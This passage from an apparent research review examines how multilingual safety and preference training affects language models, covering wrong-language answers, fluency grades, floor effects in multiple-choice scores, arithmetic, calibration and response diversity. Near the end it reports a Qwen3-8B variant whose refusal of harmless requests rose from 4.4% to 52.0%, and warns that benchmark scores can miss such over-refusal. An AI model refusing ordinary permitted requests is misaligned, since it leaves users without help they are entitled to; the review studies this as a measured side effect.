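| Portuguese | 55.63 | 55.02 | 55.46 | 100.0 | 59.6 | 99.5 |
| German | 53.43 | 53.37 | 53.81 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| Czech | 49.94 | 49.54 | 49.75 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 40.8 |
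| Slovak | not tested | not tested | not tested | 73.8 | 62.5 | 23.4 |
| Slovenian | not tested | not tested | not tested | 87.1 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

After English-only training, consistency dropped most in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The paper's text gives these drops as nearly 40%, but its detailed table shows drops of 41 to 50 percentage points. The German MMLU score rose slightly in the same run. Global MMLU does not cover Slovak or Slovenian, so it could not have shown any change in those languages.

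Training a model on text in a language did not reliably keep it answering in that language. Balanced training included 2,889 refusals written in French, yet the share of French prompts the model answered in French fell from 97.9% to 22.3%. Its French MMLU score fell by 0.16 points.

The DPO loss may explain this. In RefusEU, both responses to a French prompt are in French, and the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Nothing in the pair rewards the model for using French, so a refusal in English can become the most likely response without increasing the loss. LIDR's Russian pairs often did reward replying in Russian. The loss can't fully explain the result, though, because when Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on French pairs alone, it still answered 95.6% of French prompts in French. After training on German pairs alone, it answered 17.0% of German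 prompts in German.

The problem mostly affects the smaller model. The 70B models answered in the right language nearly 100% of the time, except in Italian after balanced training (86.1%).

The consistency figures also seem to come from the harmful test prompts, of which there were 1,400 per language. The starting model's Slovak score of 73.79% matches 1,033 out of 1,400. Since the trained models refused nearly all of these prompts, most of the wrong-language answers were probably refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, tested for comparison, almost always refuses with the same English sentence. A Czech user who asks the trained Llama model for a soup recipe may therefore still get an answer in Czech.

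In other experiments, language consistency also improved while multiple-choice scores stayed the same. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that ORPO reduced wrong-language output without a significant drop on HAE-RAE, a Korean multiple-choice test. In *TLPO* (2026), SFT and the paper's own token-level method both achieved average pass rates above 99% on tests for language confusion. SFT lowered accuracy on other tasks the most, while the token-level method kept it about the same. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor substitute for checking the language of the answers.

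### Fluency and correctness

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested ordinary requests by writing 50 prompts per language that asked the model to rephrase a text, give an opinion or write a polite request. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning how well each answer did what the prompt asked.

They report that training the 8B model lowered both correctness and fluency grades more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The correctness grades fit this description. In the six languages the paper counts as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), the average fell from 2.05 to 1.71 after balanced training and to 1.14 after English-only training. In the high-resource languages, it fell from 3.76 to 3.64 after balanced training and rose to 3.95 after English-only training. The fluency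 grades do not fit, because the low-resource average rose from 2.04 to about 2.46 in both runs.

The tables may contain an error. The starting model's fluency and correctness grades are identical to two decimal places in all six low-resource languages, so one set is probably a copy of the other. If the correctness grades are the copy, the true fall in correctness is unknown. The number of prompts is also uncertain. An average of 50 whole-number grades must be a multiple of 0.02, but many of the published values are not, such as 3.07 for German fluency, which would fit 30 prompts.

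Even 50 prompts are a small test, and the paper gives no evidence that the grading model is a good judge of Latvian. These results justify more careful tests of writing in low-resource languages, but they don't show how much the training harmed that writing.

In a further experiment, the researchers translated each prompt into English, had the 8B model answer in English, and translated the answer back with a separate model. In low-resource languages, this earned better grades than answering directly, even for Meta's original model. The 8B model could apparently often produce a good answer in English but wrote it badly in Latvian or Slovak. A multiple-choice test would not reveal this weakness because the model only chooses an answer and doesn't have to write one.

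### When a score has no room to fall

Sometimes a multiple-choice test can't show a loss of the knowledge it is meant to measure. If a model already scores about what it would by guessing, forgetting more will hardly lower its score (a floor effect).

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its score is

$$S=k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

If the model then forgets a share $\varphi$ of what it knew, its score falls by $\varphi\,(S-0.25)$, in proportion to how far the score was above guessing. The next table shows what would happen if a model forgot a tenth of what it knew in each language.

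| Model, language and test | Score before | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English Global MMLU | 64.46 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Lithuanian Global MMLU | 40.90 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Thai MMMLU | 25.63 | 0.06 |

The Thai score comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*. They trained two models to be safer in six languages, using reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the model's reasoning and its final answer about whether a request is safe. They updated only a small share of the parameters. Under the simple formula, if Qwen3-8B had lost all its knowledge in Thai, its score would have fallen by only 0.63 points. The standard error of such a score, based on about 14,000 questions, is nearly 0.4 points.

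But Qwen3-8B has some ability in Thai, since it solved 85.2% of the Thai problems in MGSM, a mathematics test with written answers. The other model, Gemma4-12B, solved 92.4% of them but scored 4.86% on Thai MMMLU. As with Llama-3 after SFT, the testing program probably could not use many of Gemma4's answers. The same may be true of Qwen3. If 45% of Qwen3's answers were usable and 57% of those were right, its score would also be about 25.6%. A 2-point fall in accuracy on the usable answers would then lower the score by 0.9 points. Either way, the test would understate any loss.

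The next table adds Qwen3's scores in the other four languages.

| Qwen3-8B, MMMLU | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Thai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.36 | 63.84 | 60.25 | 55.48 | 25.63 | 55.11 |
| After | 69.28 | 64.32 | 59.04 | 57.61 | 26.98 | 55.45 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a modest overall improvement. The average rose by 0.34 points, but English fell by 1.08 and Japanese by 1.21. Without Thai, the language in which the score is least informative, the average rose by only 0.08 points.

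Floor effects also change how we should read the RefusEU results. After balanced training, the 8B model's score fell by 0.54 points in Lithuanian and 0.13 in English, which is 3.4% and 0.3% of its margin over guessing. If the losses are real, the model lost about ten times as large a share of that margin in Lithuanian as in English.

### Arithmetic on 250 problems

Mathematics problems with written solutions avoid some of these difficulties, because guessing rarely gives the right number. In the LIDR paper, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LIDR and tested it on MGSM, a set of such problems with 250 in each language.

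| MGSM, percent correct | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.0 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| After round two | 72.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.8 |

The gains outside English are too large to be noise. In Spanish the model solved 46 more problems. Some of the Russian gain may come from the model answering in Russian more consistently, since the share of solutions to Russian problems written in the wrong language fell from 7.6% to 0.4%. But such solutions were too rare to explain most of the gain.

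The two-point rise in English represents only five more problems solved, 180 instead of 175, and each score has a standard error of 2.9 points. If 25 answers changed, 15 for the better and 10 for the worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable about 21% of the time. The same caution applies to the SFT comparison in the same table, where Yang and colleagues describe a fall in the English score from 70.0% to 68.0% as a decline, although the difference is again only five problems.

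Yang and colleagues trained the model for this experiment on prompts from GSM8K, which exercise the skill being tested, so these gains don't show that LIDR's general training preserves arithmetic. They did not report MGSM scores for the model trained on general instructions. This omission matters because ordinary DPO in English had lowered the GSM8K score of ICR's starting model by more than 7 points.

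### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and each of the others 20% earns the same point as one that gives the right option 97%. If training makes a model more confident in all its answers, right and wrong, the score stays the same but the probabilities become less useful for spotting possible mistakes.

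Researchers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure this, they usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The $n$ answers are divided into $M$ groups. Group $B_m$ contains $|B_m|$ answers, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 95% confident in every answer but 60% of them are right, the error is 0.35.

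Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that the alignment tax should include lost calibration. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, to compare seven pretrained models with their developers' aligned versions. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 3 points, but calibration error rose at least fivefold in every model. The tests were only in English, and the comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training.

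In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train three pretrained models on instructions in high-resource languages, then tested them on Global MMLU in 42 languages.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, full alignment | MMLU-Pro, English | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
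| Qwen2.5-7B, full alignment | MMLU-Pro, English | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Global MMLU | 43.1 | 44.0 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | Global MMLU | 35.4 | 39.1 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Gemma2-2B, SFT | Global MMLU | 32.6 | 35.9 | 0.051 | 0.185 |

Judged by accuracy alone, SFT appears to have helped all three models. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, confidence rose but accuracy did not. SFT did not worsen calibration in every case, since Mistral's calibration error fell slightly on MMLU-ProX, a second multilingual test.

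Preference training may also harm calibration, but the direct evidence is in English. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on Qwen3-4B with the same data and reports that DPO worsened calibration while SFT did not. The preferred responses were correct answers to test-like tasks and the rejected ones were wrong or empty, so the experiment differs from training on users' preferences. SFT did better here than in the experiment by Huang and colleagues because training on correct answers to the same kind of question can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, which training on general instructions doesn't do.

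Released models are often poorly calibrated outside English. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families. Llama 3's calibration error on MMMLU was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya, a family built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, with errors of 20.7% in English and 26.8% in other languages. Zhou and colleagues link these patterns to how developers aligned the models. But they compared finished models, which also differ in pretraining, so we can't tell how much alignment contributed.

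The damage is at least partly avoidable. Huang and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the model to assign a little probability to other tokens instead of 100% to the target token. This cut Llama's calibration error from 0.073 to 0.038 with no loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues got a similar benefit by blending the parameters of the pretrained and aligned models.

### Less varied responses

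Each multiple-choice question has one correct option, so these tests do not measure whether a model can still produce varied answers after alignment. A user who asks for ten bakery names, for example, wants ten different ideas.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured how varied language models' responses are in 13 languages. They had 23 models write 50 responses each to 390 open-ended prompts, then turned each text into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. Two responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for responses from two different people. Responses from two different models were also more alike than those from two people in every language except Basque.

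That study has no models from before alignment, so it can't show that alignment reduced variety. The gap between models and people was larger in languages that a model handled well, which points to another possible cause. Low similarity can also result from incoherent text, which is why the smallest Gemma models looked varied in Japanese and Basque.

The best evidence comparing stages of training is again in English. *Mind the Gap* (2025) followed two OLMo models through training and tested them on creative-writing prompts. Variety fell at each of the first stages, and DPO reduced it much more than SFT did. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can raise a model's variety as well as lower it, bringing it closer to that of the target text.

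The result also depends on what researchers count as variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes an experiment in which preference-tuned models wrote programs that varied less in wording and structure but included a greater range of working solutions, mainly because more of the programs ran.

Methods like LIDR, which use English answers as the standard, could make a model's Russian or Spanish answers more like its English ones. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves for future work the closely related question of whether aligning a model's internal representations of other languages with English reduces the variety of its output in those languages.

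### Why researchers still use multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests are supposed to ignore most of these losses, because a written answer mixes knowledge with language, length, tone and willingness to respond. If a model's written answers get worse, the model may have forgotten something or may only have changed how it writes. Zhou and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for their main experiments partly because the correct answers are clear, whereas automatic measures of written answers often give conflicting results.

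Multiple-choice tests are worth including because they can help a developer work out what went wrong. In RefusEU, the 8B model gave answers in the wrong language, but its steady French MMLU score suggests that it could still read French and had not forgotten much of what it knew. A developer could not have learned this from the wrong-language answers alone. Knowing it, the developer would look for a fix that restores the language of the answers, without having to retrain the model on facts.

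Multiple-choice scoring removes the effects of style, but it also leaves out abilities that most people would count as general, such as writing correct Slovak or working through a calculation. If a model's score started well above guessing, a steady score is evidence that the model can still pick out the right answers to exam questions about as often as before, but not that it can still answer those questions as well when a user asks them.

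Log-likelihood scoring could entirely miss a large increase in how often a model refuses harmless requests. As a comparison for their method, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B by updating randomly chosen parameters. It resisted attacks nearly as well as the main version, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 4.4% to 52.0%.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 models judge written answers in the LIDR and ICR experiments, which provides evidence against some of these failures that benchmark scores alone do not. Average win rates rose in both experiments, which would be unlikely if the models had started to refuse ordinary requests or answer them in the wrong language. But judging one answer per prompt can't reveal a loss of variety, and win rates don't measure calibration. Calibration would have been easy to check, since the testing program had already calculated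 the probability of every option.
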